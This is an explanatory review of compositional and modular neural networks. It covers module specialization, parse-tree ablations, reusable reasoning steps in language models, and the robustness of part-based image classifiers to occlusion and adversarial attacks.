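The model mostly kept whichever layout it started with. This makes sense if both the tree and the other layout can fit the 144 training questions, because the training error would then barely differ between them. A starting probability of 0.1 is also generous, because there were only two possible layouts here, and the number grows exponentially with the complexity of the questions.

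The Residual model that started at 0.5 made few errors even though it never settled on the tree layout. When Bahdanau and his co-authors tested its two layouts separately, the tree was right about 99% of the time and the chain about 60%. The model averages the two layouts' probabilities, so the tree's confident answers usually outweighed the chain's near-random ones, but the model was less confident than a pure tree.

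In another experiment, they fixed the tree but let each module learn which words of the question to respond to. With one partner per object, the average error was 27.2%. With two partners it fell to 2.8%, and nine runs out of ten were almost perfect, while MAC succeeded in only one out of ten. With a single partner, the first object's name completely determines the second's, so a module that should respond to the second name can respond to the first instead without making any mistakes in training. Adding another partner breaks this link. Slightly more varied training data can therefore replace some of the designer's knowledge, provided the rest of the structure is right.

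### Collapse and specialization

SQOOP has only three modules. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, studied what happens with up to 32, and trained about 20,000 models to find out. Their data follow a set of rules, and each example carries a label that indicates which rule applies. In the simplest case, an example has two inputs x₁ and x₂ and a rule label c, and the correct output is

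y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂.

One rule might add the inputs (α = β = 1), while another might subtract the second from the first (α = 1, β = −1). Each model has as many modules as there are rules, so ideally each module would learn one rule. The model's output is a weighted sum of the modules' outputs, and the weights show which modules it is using.

Mittal and his co-authors compared four designs. The first is a single network with no modules. The second is the standard modular design, in which the modules compute their own weights from the whole input. The third computes the weights from the rule label alone, so x₁ and x₂ can't affect them. In the fourth, the experimenters assign each rule to its own module by hand.

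Modules can fail to divide up the work in two ways. Collapse means that some modules are hardly ever used. One of the measures of it is

collapse = 1 − R × (share of use of the least-used module),

where R is the number of rules. It is 0 if the model uses all modules equally and 1 if it never uses one of them. But low collapse isn't enough, since a model that picked modules at random would use them all equally without any of them learning a particular rule. Specialization therefore needs its own measures. One of them is

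1 − I(module; rule) / log R,

where I is the mutual information, or how much knowing the module reveals about the rule. It is 0 when each module handles exactly one rule and 1 when the choice of module has nothing to do with the rule.

Suppose there are four equally common rules. Modules 1 and 2 handle one rule each, module 3 is never used, and module 4 handles the other two rules. Because module 3 is never used, the collapse score is 1 − 4 × 0 = 1, the worst possible. The mutual information is 1.5 bits out of a possible log₂ 4 = 2, so the specialization score is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25, which means the model has still learned to sort the rules fairly well.

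The models with hand-assigned modules performed best in most comparisons and learned faster, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. Standard modular models usually beat the single network, but often only slightly, and the single network was sometimes better when there were few rules. Collapse and poor specialization both got worse as the number of rules increased. Computing the weights from the rule label alone helped a little, but the modules were still far from cleanly specialized.

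This gap is an optimisation error, because a better solution was available and training didn't find it. The models didn't lack data, since every training step used new examples. They didn't lack expressive power either, since Mittal and colleagues proved that, given enough capacity, both the standard modular model and the single network can express everything the hand-assigned model can. However, they didn't tune the training settings for each model, so the gap might shrink with tuning. They suggest adding a penalty for using modules unequally, as some large language models already do. This counters collapse directly, but choosing modules at random would also satisfy the penalty, so it doesn't guarantee specialization.

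### Helping training to find the modules

Boopathy and colleagues met the same obstacle in their experiments. Their theory predicts that the number of examples a suitable modular network needs does not grow with the dimension of the task. In their first task, the network must predict a sum of several wavy functions, each depending only on the input's position along one hidden direction. A modular network should find these directions and give each one a module. When the modules started from random directions, the network needed more examples than one without modules.

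So they developed a way to choose better starting directions. For any set of directions, many settings of the modules' weights will fit the training data exactly, and the method looks at the smallest of them. Their hypothesis was that wrong directions make the data harder to fit, which requires larger weights. They therefore adjust the directions to minimise

‖θ₁‖² + … + ‖θ_K‖² = yᵀ𝐊⁻¹y,

where the θs are the weights of the K modules, y is the list of training outputs, and the matrix 𝐊 records how similar each pair of training inputs looks to the modules. Ordinary training of the whole network follows.

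With this start, the modular network needed fewer examples than either of the others, and its directions came close to the true ones. It did nearly as well as a network given the true directions, and slightly better on low-dimensional versions of the task. Freezing the directions after the first stage made the results much worse, so the method provides a good starting point, but the directions still need further training.

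The second task joins several CIFAR-10 photographs into one long input and asks for the class of each. In a version with six photographs, Boopathy et al. tested the networks only on combinations of classes that had not occurred in training. The ordinary network classified 42.6% of the photographs correctly, the modular network with a random start 45.3%, and the modular network with the better start 49.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

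These figures are evidence that modules help, but not that they help with new combinations in particular. On the standard version of the task, which allows the same combinations in training and testing, the three networks scored 42.9%, 45.7% and 50.5%. New combinations lowered each network's score by less than one percentage point, including that of the network without modules. The designers also built knowledge of the task into the modular networks by making all their modules share the same weights, which suits a task that repeats the same job six times. This may account for part of the gain, since sharing filters also gave convolutional networks most of their advantage on artificial hierarchies. When the experimenters added strong noise to the training images, the better start no longer helped, and both modular networks scored about 34.7%.

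### Replacing the parse tree of a sentence

Outside artificial data, linguists decompose real sentences with parse trees, which group words into phrases and phrases into sentences. Some networks start with a list of numbers for each word and, following the tree, merge the lists for neighbouring words or phrases until one list represents the whole sentence. These networks had done well on several language tasks, and many researchers credited their use of grammar.

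*On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the parse tree with trees that ignore grammar. A balanced tree splits the sentence in half, then each half in half, and so on. A left-branching tree merges the first two words, then adds each later word in turn. A right-branching tree starts from the last two words and works backwards. The table gives results for four of the paper's ten tasks, averaged over five runs. In the versions with a tree, another network first processed the sentence in both directions to give each word some context. The version without a tree uses only a two-way network of this kind.

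| Structure | Relation between two words (accuracy) | Inference between sentences (accuracy) | English–Chinese translation (BLEU) | Reproducing the sentence (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse tree | 68.6 | 82.8 | 22.2 | 72.9 |
| Balanced tree | 69.6 | 82.6 | 22.3 | 76.0 |
| Left-branching tree | 67.7 | 82.8 | 21.6 | 72.9 |
| Right-branching tree | 68.7 | 82.8 | 23.1 | 80.4 |
| No tree | 67.4 | 82.8 | 21.3 | 67.0 |

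BLEU measures how closely the output matches a reference text. Trees were better than no tree on three of these tasks, but the parse tree was never clearly the best. The trees' extra parameters can't fully explain the gains, since the left-branching tree has as many parameters as the balanced one and usually did worse.

The shape of the tree explains the scores better. In a balanced tree over 16 words, information from each word passes through only 4 merges, while in a right-branching tree it can pass through as many as 15. Shi and colleagues generated random trees of varying depth for the three tasks where the balanced tree had a large lead over the network without a tree, and found that shallower trees generally did better. The right-branching tree is deep, but it helps on tasks where the network writes a sentence because it keeps the first words, which are used first, closest to the top.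 On some tasks, a simpler change can substitute for a balanced tree. When the task was to identify the relation between two words, weighting words by importance raised the accuracy of the network without a tree to 72.5%, the same as the balanced tree achieved with that addition.

Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, also tested random trees. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a varied collection of texts, the network scored 68.2% with either parse trees or balanced trees and 68.0% with random trees, while a simple network that read from left to right scored 69.1%. Without the layer that gives each word its context, the network scored 67.6% with parse trees and 66.2% with random trees. Each score is the best of five runs, so the 1.4-point difference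 is only weak evidence that grammar may help a little when nothing else supplies context.

Williams and colleagues also examined two models that learn their own trees. The better one scored 69.5%, the highest of all, even though its trees matched those of a standard parser less well than random trees did and differed considerably from one training run to the next. Its trees were also shallow, with an average depth of 4.1, compared with 3.9 for balanced trees and 5.7 for the parser's. The other model learned to merge words strictly from left to right in nearly every case, which made it almost the same as a network with no tree. Williams and colleagues suggest that a shallow tree may be easier to learn from because each word passes through fewer steps.

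The choice of tree mattered less in these results than the choice of layout did on SQOOP, where the wrong layout was disastrous, probably for two reasons. The sentence networks pass hundreds of numbers through each merge, so even a badly chosen tree can carry most of the information needed at the top. Their test sentences also resembled the training sentences, and the chain on SQOOP did well too under similar conditions, with every pair in training. Equal scores on familiar data therefore mean that the grammatical content of the tree wasn't the source of the benefit on those tasks, but it might still help with new combinations of words, which neither study tested directly.

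### Reusable modules in language-model reasoning

Language models today have no built-in parse tree, but they solve problems in steps. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether training can teach such a model reusable steps without changing its architecture. They distinguish skills, which are single operations, from routing mechanisms, which control what earlier results a step receives. Their test problems combine 24 text-transforming functions with 10 routing mechanisms. For example, a three-step problem may send only the first result to the third step, or both the first and the second.

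Their theory gives conditions under which the hidden modules can be recovered from written solutions. Each choice of module must leave a distinctive clue in the text that depends on no other choice. For instance, the line after 2(x + 3) = 14 is x + 3 = 7 if the solver divides first and 2x + 6 = 14 if the solver expands first. Only some combinations of steps may be valid, and no two hidden choices may have exactly the same connections. If these and some more technical conditions hold, any two models of this form that produce the same solutions with the same probabilities must contain the same modules, apart from their names. A further theorem covers new problems if the training data include a compatible example of every local connection between modules that those problems need.

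These theorems assume that the exact distribution of solutions is known and that the model has a particular hierarchical form. A language model may not have this form, so the theorems don't prove that training will find the modules.

The training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate written solutions that led to correct answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempted problems itself, and training reinforced the attempts whose final string was correct. Kong and his co-authors explain why the second stage can separate steps that always occur together in the written solutions. Suppose 10 out of 100 attempts include a certain step, and 6 of these succeed, compared with 9 of the other 90. The step then appears in 10% of all attempts but 40% of the successful ones (6 of 15), so reinforcing successes makes it more common. Reinforcement can't do this if the model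 never tries the step, so the first stage has to supply it.

Reinforcement learning produced large gains on new combinations of functions. In one experiment with three-step problems, it raised accuracy from 22% to 55% on new combinations and from 83% to 98% on combinations the model had already seen. When the first stage of training left out 4 of the functions, accuracy on new combinations reached only 36%, even though reinforcement learning used all the functions.

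The choice of problems for the second stage also mattered. Kong and colleagues started with a model that had studied three-step solutions and scored 4.8% on new four-step problems. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised the score to 14.8%, while reinforcement learning on three-step problems raised it to 42.6%. In another test, they removed 8 of the functions from the second stage and then put them back. Performance on longer problems recovered when the model practised these functions in combinations, but not when it practised them in isolation. The model did best on new combinations when the two stages shared no combinations.

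This qualifies the theoretical case for training on each part separately. Danhofer and colleagues showed that a function becomes learnable if there is a training set for each of its simple parts, but a model that has learned the parts must still learn to connect them. Models also needed variety on SQOOP, where a second partner for each object was often enough for the modules to learn their separate roles.

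Kong and his co-authors measured accuracy and did not look for modules inside the network, so their evidence shows only that the model behaves as if it had reusable parts. They also compared the solutions that two versions of the Qwen3-4B language model, one tuned with reinforcement learning, gave to 643 mathematics problems. The tuned version used a greater variety of short sequences of steps. This fits their account, but a model that explores more could also produce more varied solutions without having separated its steps into modules.

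### When nobody knows the true structure

All of these experimenters could compare their models with the right answer because it had been written down, by linguists in the case of sentences and by the experimenters themselves in the other cases. With photographs, a designer can't assign modules to the true rules by hand or calculate how well the modules match them. The right number of modules is also unknown, whereas Mittal and his co-authors always set it equal to the number of rules. They also tailored the rules to each type of network, and Boopathy and his co-authors chose tasks whose parts add up the way their modules' outputs do. Success on such tasks doesn't show how many real tasks divide so neatly.

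Real data can also have more than one valid decomposition. Williams and her co-authors discuss the sentence "I saw the man with the telescope", which has one tree if the man had the telescope and another if the speaker looked through it. A model that always gives this sentence the same tree would be wrong for one of the two meanings, and only the context can show which meaning is intended.

Real datasets contain many unplanned regularities, which artificial data can leave out or, as in SQOOP, include on purpose. Bahdanau et al. cite networks that answer "snow" when asked what covers the ground, regardless of the picture, because that is the most common answer in the training data. A modular network can learn the same shortcut, so one can't tell from its accuracy on similar questions whether its modules do their intended jobs.

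Researchers can still replace one decomposition with another on real data, as the sentence studies did. But if a model scores equally well with either tree, the tree may not matter for the task, or both trees may be equally wrong.

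## Part-based image classifiers under occlusion and attack

Image classification is a good way to test whether a model built from parts keeps working when some parts are missing or wrong. Although nobody can write down the true structure of a photograph, an object's parts are visible, and an experimenter can cover or corrupt them. Some of the networks tested find their own parts, others must mark parts from a human-written list before classifying the object, and a few use part labels only during training.

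### How a compositional network scores an image

In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) modified VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network. They replaced its final layers, which convert features into a class, with a probability model based on parts.

The lower layers of VGG-16 turn a photograph into a coarse grid. Each position p in the grid has a feature vector fₚ, a list of numbers that describes that patch of the photograph. Vectors from patches that look alike point in similar directions. Kortylewski and his co-authors sorted the vectors from all the training images into clusters, and the central direction of each cluster, μₖ, became one entry in a dictionary of parts. Nobody labels the entries, but the patches in a cluster often show the same kind of thing, such as a car tyre. The probability of a feature vector, given part k, is

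p(fₚ | k) = exp(σ μₖ · fₚ) / Z,

where μₖ · fₚ measures how well the two directions match (1 is a perfect match), σ sets how strict the comparison is, and Z is a constant. With the paper's value of σ = 30, a vector with a match of 0.9 is about 20 times less likely than one with a perfect match.

Each class y also has a map of weights, α, which give the chance of finding part k at position p. For a car seen from the side, the weights for tyres are high near the bottom left and bottom right. A car looks different from the front, so every class has four maps, and training assigns each of them to a typical viewpoint m. An outlier model covers everything that isn't the object. Its weights, β, come from photographs that contain none of the objects, and they are the same at every position. The score of class y for a photograph with feature grid F is

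p(F | y) = max over m of ∏ₚ max[ (1 − π) Σₖ α(p,k,y,m) p(fₚ | k), π Σₖ β(k) p(fₚ | k) ],

where π is a fixed prior probability that something hides the object at a given position. At each position, the inner maximum picks whichever explanation fits better, the expected part or an outlier. The network multiplies the results over all positions and chooses the class with the highest score. (It actually has five outlier models and uses the best-fitting one.)

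Suppose the grid has two positions and the photograph shows a bicycle with a sticker over its wheel. The table gives made-up values for the terms inside the inner maximum.

| Position | Bicycle | Pram | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (handlebars visible) | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Bottom (sticker) | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Without the outlier model, the bicycle scores 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.00008 and the pram scores 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the sticker changes the answer to "pram". With the outlier model, both classes get 0.02 at the bottom, so the bicycle scores 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, the pram scores 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, and the classifier correctly answers "bicycle".

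The outlier model limits how much a sticker can lower the right class's score, but not how much it can raise a wrong class's score. If the sticker shows a convincing pram wheel, the pram's value at the bottom rises to 0.8, and the pram wins with a score of 0.04. A real grid has many more positions, so a small sticker has less influence.

The dictionary is a learned decomposition, and training needs only class labels. The designers chose the rest, including the number of viewpoints and the rule that each position counts separately. Because of that rule, the model checks whether parts are in the right places but not whether they connect.

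### Vehicles behind other objects

Kortylewski and colleagues tested the network on photographs of vehicles partly hidden by other objects. The table shows how accuracy changes with the share of the vehicle that is hidden, for the version that combines features from two layers of VGG-16. For the lower two rows, the training images had artificial obstacles pasted over them.

| Network and training images | 0% hidden | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
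|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, unobstructed | 99.1 | 88.7 | 78.8 | 63.0 |
| Compositional, unobstructed | 99.4 | 95.3 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| VGG-16, pasted obstacles | 99.3 | 92.3 | 89.9 | 80.8 |
| Compositional, pasted obstacles | 99.4 | 95.8 | 91.8 | 90.4 |

The compositional network was more accurate than VGG-16 at every level of occlusion and no less accurate on unobstructed vehicles. However, pasting obstacles onto the training images gave VGG-16 much of the same benefit. This reduced the gap between the two networks from 12.1 percentage points to 1.9 in the 40–60% occlusion group, and from 23.3 to 9.6 in the most heavily occluded group. The latter group has only 73 photographs, so 9.6 points is a difference of seven photographs.

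An earlier version of the compositional model did worse than VGG-16 on unobstructed vehicles, scoring 92.1% against 99.2% on PASCAL3D+, another set of vehicle photographs. The earlier version reduced the features at each position to yes-or-no values before comparing them with the class maps. The newer version keeps the full values and scored 99.3%. As with the wrong tree on four bits, the loss depended on how much information could pass through the structure.

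### Adversarial patches on vehicles

An adversarial patch is a harder test than an ordinary obstacle, because the attacker chooses its content and position to cause an error. In *Robustness Out of the Box*, Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) tested the compositional network against two black-box attacks, in which the attacker only submits images and observes the network's outputs. Texture PatchAttack uses reinforcement learning to choose a texture, cut out a piece and place it on the image. Sparse-RS changes the patch's pixels and position at random and keeps the changes that help the attack.

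A single texture patch covering up to 10% of a PASCAL3D+ image had an attack success rate of 91.6% against VGG-16, 34.2% against VGG-16 with adversarial training on patches, and 7.8% against the compositional network. The three networks had similar clean accuracy (98.8%, 96.0% and 98.2%), which fell to about 8%, 63% and 91% under this attack. The Sparse-RS attack was stronger, with success rates of 99.6%, 75.4% and 18.0%.

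The compositional network's advantage shrank as the attacks got harder. When the attacker split the same total area into eight patches, 49.2% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 95.7% on the adversarially trained network. With a single patch that could cover half the image, the success rates were 71.8% and 96.1%.

Adversarial training could also do better than it did here. Cosgrove and colleagues trained that network on a weaker kind of patch than the test used, because training against Texture PatchAttack would have taken too much computation. The compositional network didn't need any patches in training.

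### Traffic signs that differ in one digit

The results were much less favourable on German traffic signs, where the compositional network's clean accuracy was only 61.7%, compared with 95.2% for VGG-16. Speed limit signs caused many of the errors, since they have the same shape and colours and differ only in their digits.

A shared dictionary is bad at distinguishing speed limit signs because its clusters group patches that look roughly alike. Cosgrove and colleagues found that signs with different limits shared generic clusters. If a "3" and a "7" fall into one cluster, the maps for 30 and 70 have the same part in the same place, and the model can't tell the signs apart. The outlier model probably makes this worse. When a digit fits a class badly, the network can treat it as an obstacle, which limits the penalty for the mismatch. This is useful when a sticker causes the mismatch, but a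 mismatched digit may be the only evidence that the answer is wrong.

Cosgrove and colleagues tried two repairs. One retrains the features so that a single position can predict the class alone. This produces separate clusters for "30" and "70", but makes the parts less reusable because they belong to particular signs. The other repair runs an ordinary network first and uses the compositional one only if the ordinary network's confidence is below a threshold. The table shows the effect of one patch covering up to 1% of the sign. The last two columns are clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed.

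| Network | Clean accuracy | Texture attack success | Accuracy under texture attack | Accuracy under Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.2 | 90.1 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| VGG-16, adversarial training | 95.5 | 79.9 | 19.2 | 19.7 |
| Compositional | 61.7 | 23.7 | 47.1 | 34.6 |
| With retrained parts | 75.9 | 40.6 | 45.1 | 27.2 |
| Also with ordinary network first, strict threshold | 85.1 | 36.4 | 54.1 | 28.9 |
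| Also with ordinary network first, looser threshold | 93.0 | 64.4 | 33.1 | 22.5 |

The version with 93.0% clean accuracy lost much of the robustness. Under Sparse-RS, its accuracy was only 2.8 points higher than the adversarially trained network's, or about 28 more of the 1,000 test signs. This would be expected if the ordinary network makes most of the decisions, because an attacker who fools it with high confidence never has to fool the compositional one. The strict threshold is a better compromise. Its attack success rate is higher than the original compositional network's, but it classifies more signs correctly under the texture attack.

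### What black-box tests leave open

A black-box search can fail even though an effective patch exists. The compositional layers are differentiable, so an attacker with the network's parameters could use gradients to design a patch. They could also find where each class's parts usually appear and put a convincing part of the wrong class there, like the pram wheel in the two-position example. In one of Cosgrove and colleagues' examples, the attack pasted pictures of wheels onto a vehicle and the network treated them as obstacles, but the attack had no access to the maps of where wheels belong.

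These experiments didn't cover faint changes spread over the whole image either. The feature vectors come from an ordinary VGG-16, so such a change could shift them at every position. An outlier model wouldn't help then, because it would have to discard the whole image.

### Naming the parts before the object

In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2023) tested faint adversarial changes to images on a model whose parts people had chosen. The model's first stage, a segmentation network, gives every pixel a score for each part and for the background. A very small classifier then names the object from these scores alone, so the decomposition into parts is fixed.

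One version of the classifier shrinks the map of each part to a 4 × 4 grid. Another reduces each part to five numbers, which are a confidence score, the two coordinates of its centre, and its spread in height and width. Both stages train together on the loss

L = (1 − c) L_class + c L_parts,

where L_class is the error in naming the object, L_parts is the error in labelling the pixels, and c sets the balance between them. The whole model has 26.7 million parameters, about the same as the 25.6 million of the comparison network, ResNet-50.

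The main dataset, Part-ImageNet, has about 24,000 photographs. Its 158 classes are grouped into 11 broad ones, such as quadruped and reptile, each with two to five parts, and the models predicted the broad class. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy, so models could be compared at nearly equal clean accuracy.

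| Training | Model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | Parts, five numbers each | 95.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | ResNet-50 | 74.7 | 37.7 |
| Adversarial | Parts, 4 × 4 grid | 85.6 | 39.4 |
| Adversarial | Parts, five numbers each | 86.5 | 39.2 |
| TRADES | ResNet-50 | 90.6 | 7.7 |
| TRADES | Parts, 4 × 4 grid | 90.9 | 19.8 |
| TRADES | Parts, five numbers each | 90.8 | 24.1 |

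Without adversarial training, an attack of this strength defeated the part model on every image, just as it did ResNet-50. With adversarial training, the part models had much better clean accuracy but were only slightly more robust.

The gain of 16.4 points under TRADES is the largest on this dataset, but it comes from a setting that gives up most of the robustness to keep clean accuracy high. At settings where both models had 83.4% clean accuracy, ResNet-50 had 31.2% robust accuracy and the grid version had 38.0%, a gap of 6.8 points. Between the most robust models of each kind, the gap is about two points. So the part models mainly reduce how much clean accuracy is lost for a given level of robustness, and hardly raise the highest robustness that this training can reach.

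The attack tests were thorough. Nicholas Carlini, whose advice on testing defences is now standard, co-wrote the paper. Every step of the model is differentiable, and its accuracy fell below 2% when the perturbation limit rose to 32/255, as it should if the gradients work. Sitawarin and colleagues also designed attacks that fool the segmentation first and the classifier second, but none was more effective than AutoAttack.

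Successful attacks usually left the outlines of the predicted parts intact but made the model label most of the object's pixels as parts of a wrong class. Checking the predicted parts against the predicted class helps little here, because the wrong parts may be consistent with the wrong class.

### Do the labels or the architecture help?

The part model differs from ResNet-50 in both architecture and labels. To separate the effects of the two, Sitawarin and colleagues trained the same two-stage model once without part labels and once with labels that outlined only the whole object. The table shows the results for the 4 × 4 version with adversarial training.

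| Model and labels | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, class only | 74.7 | 37.7 |
| Two-stage, class only | 76.9 | 39.6 |
| Two-stage, outline of whole object | 83.5 | 39.2 |
| Two-stage, parts | 85.6 | 39.4 |

They conclude that most of the improvement comes from the part labels, which is true of clean accuracy but not of robust accuracy. Robust accuracy rose by about two points without part labels and didn't rise further with them. Without part labels, nothing makes the first stage mark heads or tails, so the small robust gain can't be due to recognising parts. It may come from the segmentation network's extra layers or from chance in a single training run. Most of the gain in clean accuracy didn't need parts either, since whole-object outlines supplied 8.8 of the 10.9 points.

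This test used ordinary adversarial training. Labels that raise clean accuracy could still contribute to the larger gains in robustness under TRADES, because TRADES can trade clean accuracy for robustness.

The arrangement of the parts made almost no difference. Shrinking the map of each part to a single number removes all information about the part's position, but the model then scored 83.9% clean and 39.9% robust, the same as the 4 × 4 version with the same training settings. In Biederman's theory, arrangement distinguishes a cup from a pail. This dataset doesn't require it because the classes don't share parts. A quadruped's head and a reptile's head are separate entries in the list, so a correct head label already identifies the class. Because the model reuses no part of one class in another, it is hardly compositional, and its part labels work more like very detailed class labels.

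Part labels gave clearer benefits for image changes not designed as attacks. With ordinary training, averaged over ten runs, the five-number version scored 65.1% on objects pasted onto mismatched backgrounds, against 58.6% for ResNet-50. It scored 85.8% against 82.3% on images with noise, blur or bad weather, and 45.7% against 40.6% on images with swapped textures. Outlines of whole objects might produce some of these gains too, especially on mismatched backgrounds, since they also teach the model where the object ends.

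Part labels take a lot of work, but the part model needs few of them. It reached 84.9% clean and 39.8% robust accuracy with real part labels on only 2,000 of 20,000 training images and labels from another segmentation network on the rest. Doubling the training set raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy to 41.9%, higher than the part model's on the original set. A part model trained on the larger set reached 44.5%.

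### Hand-written rules for connecting parts

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, went further and wrote rules for how the parts connect. Their model, ROCK, takes its inspiration directly from Biederman. It labels each pixel with a part and keeps only the largest connected region for each part. It then checks which regions touch. One rule for birds, for example, is that the head should touch the torso. The score for class c is

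S_c = Σ N_r × match(r) × P_r / Σ N_r,

where both sums run over the rules r for that class. N_r is how often the connection occurs in the training images, match(r) is 1 if the two regions touch and 0 if they don't, and P_r adds up the network's confidence over the pixels of both regions. If 900 training images show a bird's head touching its torso and 300 show a wing touching the torso, the first rule has a weight of 0.75 and the second 0.25.

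Because match(r) jumps between 0 and 1, it gives an attacker no gradient to follow. Li and colleagues therefore designed five attacks to work around this and reported whichever did the most damage. Four were meant to corrupt the segmentation, for instance by getting every pixel labelled as background. The fifth left out match(r) and attacked the rest of the score.

On 125 classes from Part-ImageNet, after a strong form of adversarial training, ROCK reached 17.3% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255, while three ordinary networks reached between 9.7% and 14.2%. A larger version of ROCK reached 20.4%, compared with 14.2% for an ordinary network of similar design. With a simpler form of adversarial training, ROCK led by only 1.3 points (11.8% against 10.5%).

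It is hard to tell how much of this robustness is real. Most of AutoAttack's attacks also need gradients, so Li and colleagues gave it the gradients from their own best attack. If there is a better way around the yes-or-no step, AutoAttack would miss it too. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, which has the same lead author, that the yes-or-no step may have made ROCK look more robust than it is.

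The component tests make the doubt more serious. On ten classes, with ordinary training and a very weak attack of 1/255, a version that segmented whole objects had 14.4% robust accuracy. Segmenting parts raised it to 19.4%, and adding the weighted rules raised it to 28.2%. The rules gave the larger gain, but they also contain the step that blocks gradients, so the experiment can't show whether that gain came from better recognition or a less effective attack. The rules also lowered clean accuracy from 84.8% to 80.7%. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the segmentation network was trained without them.

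ROCK also shows that black-box tests can greatly overestimate robustness. On the same ten classes, it kept 52.3% accuracy under a black-box attack with a limit of 8/255, but the best of the five gradient-based attacks reduced it to 8.6% with a limit of 2/255. The patch attacks on the compositional network were also black-box attacks. They may overestimate robustness much less, because that network has no similar yes-or-no step and patches are a different kind of attack, but only an attack that uses the network's parameters could confirm this.

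### Part labels for all 1,000 ImageNet classes

These experiments used small datasets with classes that divide easily into parts. PartImageNet++ extends part labels to all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, the standard benchmark for image recognition. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours marking parts in 100 photographs for each of 910 classes, and the labels for the other 90 classes come from Part-ImageNet. Li and colleagues then trained a segmentation network on these 100,000 photographs and used it to label parts in the rest of the roughly 1.3 million training images.

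Their classifier is a plain ResNet-50 that uses parts only as training labels. During training, small extra branches predict the part labels from the network's internal features at three levels of detail. They then remove the branches, which leaves a network with 25.6 million parameters that has no component for any part and can use any feature of the image.

The table compares it with the same network trained without part labels. Both had adversarial training with a limit of 4/255. The last two attacks limit the total change to the image rather than the change to each pixel, and each does so in a different way.

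| Test | No part labels | Part labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 67.1 | 67.8 |
| 4/255 per pixel | 38.1 | 39.1 |
| 8/255 per pixel | 12.6 | 13.6 |
| Sum of all changes (ℓ₁) | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Length of the change as a vector (ℓ₂) | 21.6 | 24.3 |
| Average of the four attacks | 19.3 | 20.8 |

The part labels helped slightly in every row. Li and colleagues tested on 10,000 images and give a 95% confidence interval of less than ±0.5 points for the four-attack average, so the 1.5-point gain in that average is probably not due to the choice of test images. The interval doesn't apply to the individual attacks. For an accuracy near 38% on 10,000 images, the usual margin is about ±1 point, so the rise from 38.1% to 39.1% is less certain, although testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Neither margin includes random differences between training runs of the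 same network. Li and colleagues' improved training recipe raised the average by more than the part labels did, gaining 2.2 points over the best earlier ResNet-50 without using any parts.

They also built a two-stage model like Sitawarin's, which has to compute the class from the predicted parts. It reached 38.7% at 4/255, against 39.1% for the plain network with part labels, a difference too small to show that either is more robust. Forcing the decision through the parts more than doubled the number of parameters, to 60.9 million, with no measurable gain in robustness.

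Part labels don't help in every design. The network without them scored 38.1%, but supervising only one level of the network with part labels gave 36.9%, supervising two levels gave 37.1%, and supervising all three without the connections that pass information from higher levels to lower ones gave 36.9%. Using only the 100,000 hand-labelled photographs for part supervision lowered the result to 33.0%, possibly because the network overfitted to them. The reported gain comes from the best of several designs, so it is probably somewhat too high.

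Whole-object outlines again gave some of the benefit of part labels. Averaged over three of the attacks (4/255, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂), the network scored about 21.6% with no extra labels, 22.3% with outlines and 23.2% with parts. At 4/255 alone, outlines gave 37.3%, slightly worse than no extra labels, so the finer division into parts seems to help.

### Why more detailed labels might help

Theoretical work suggests that more detailed labels could make a network more robust without any change to its architecture. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied a two-layer network whose data fall into k clusters, with centres that are at right angles to each other and have length √d, where d is the number of inputs. Each of two classes contains many clusters. They prove that when the network trains on class labels alone, each neuron comes to respond to an average of the clusters in a class,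 which makes the network easy to attack.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a neuron's weights are the sum of k cluster centres. For an input at one of these centres, the neuron's response is d, because the other centres are at right angles and contribute nothing. The weight vector has length √(kd), so an attacker who moves the input directly against it lowers the response by √(kd) for each unit of distance. The response reaches zero after a distance of

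d / √(kd) = √(d/k).

If the neuron responds to a single cluster, its weights have length √d and the attacker must move the input by √d. With 100 clusters, that is ten times as far. The paper proves that a network trained to predict the cluster, not only the class, learns the clusters separately and is robust to perturbations of order √d.

"Quadruped head" is a more detailed label than "quadruped", and the paper cites the part-label experiments as support, but they match the theory only loosely. In the theory each input belongs to one cluster, while a photograph of a dog shows a head, legs and a tail together. Ordinary training is also enough for robustness in the theorem, but Sitawarin's part-labelled models had no robustness at 8/255 without adversarial training. With adversarial training, the part labels raised clean accuracy rather than robust accuracy. The theory may explain the gains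 on ImageNet, but it doesn't explain these earlier results.

### Choosing parts for a hammer, a maraca and a flatworm

The PartImageNet++ team had to decide what the parts of each of 1,000 classes were before labelling them. They first looked them up in Wikidata, a public database, which divides a hammer into a handle, a striker and a hammerhead. For classes without a clear entry, they asked volunteers which parts mattered for recognising the object. Most quadrupeds got a head, body, feet and tail, but a ram also got horns.

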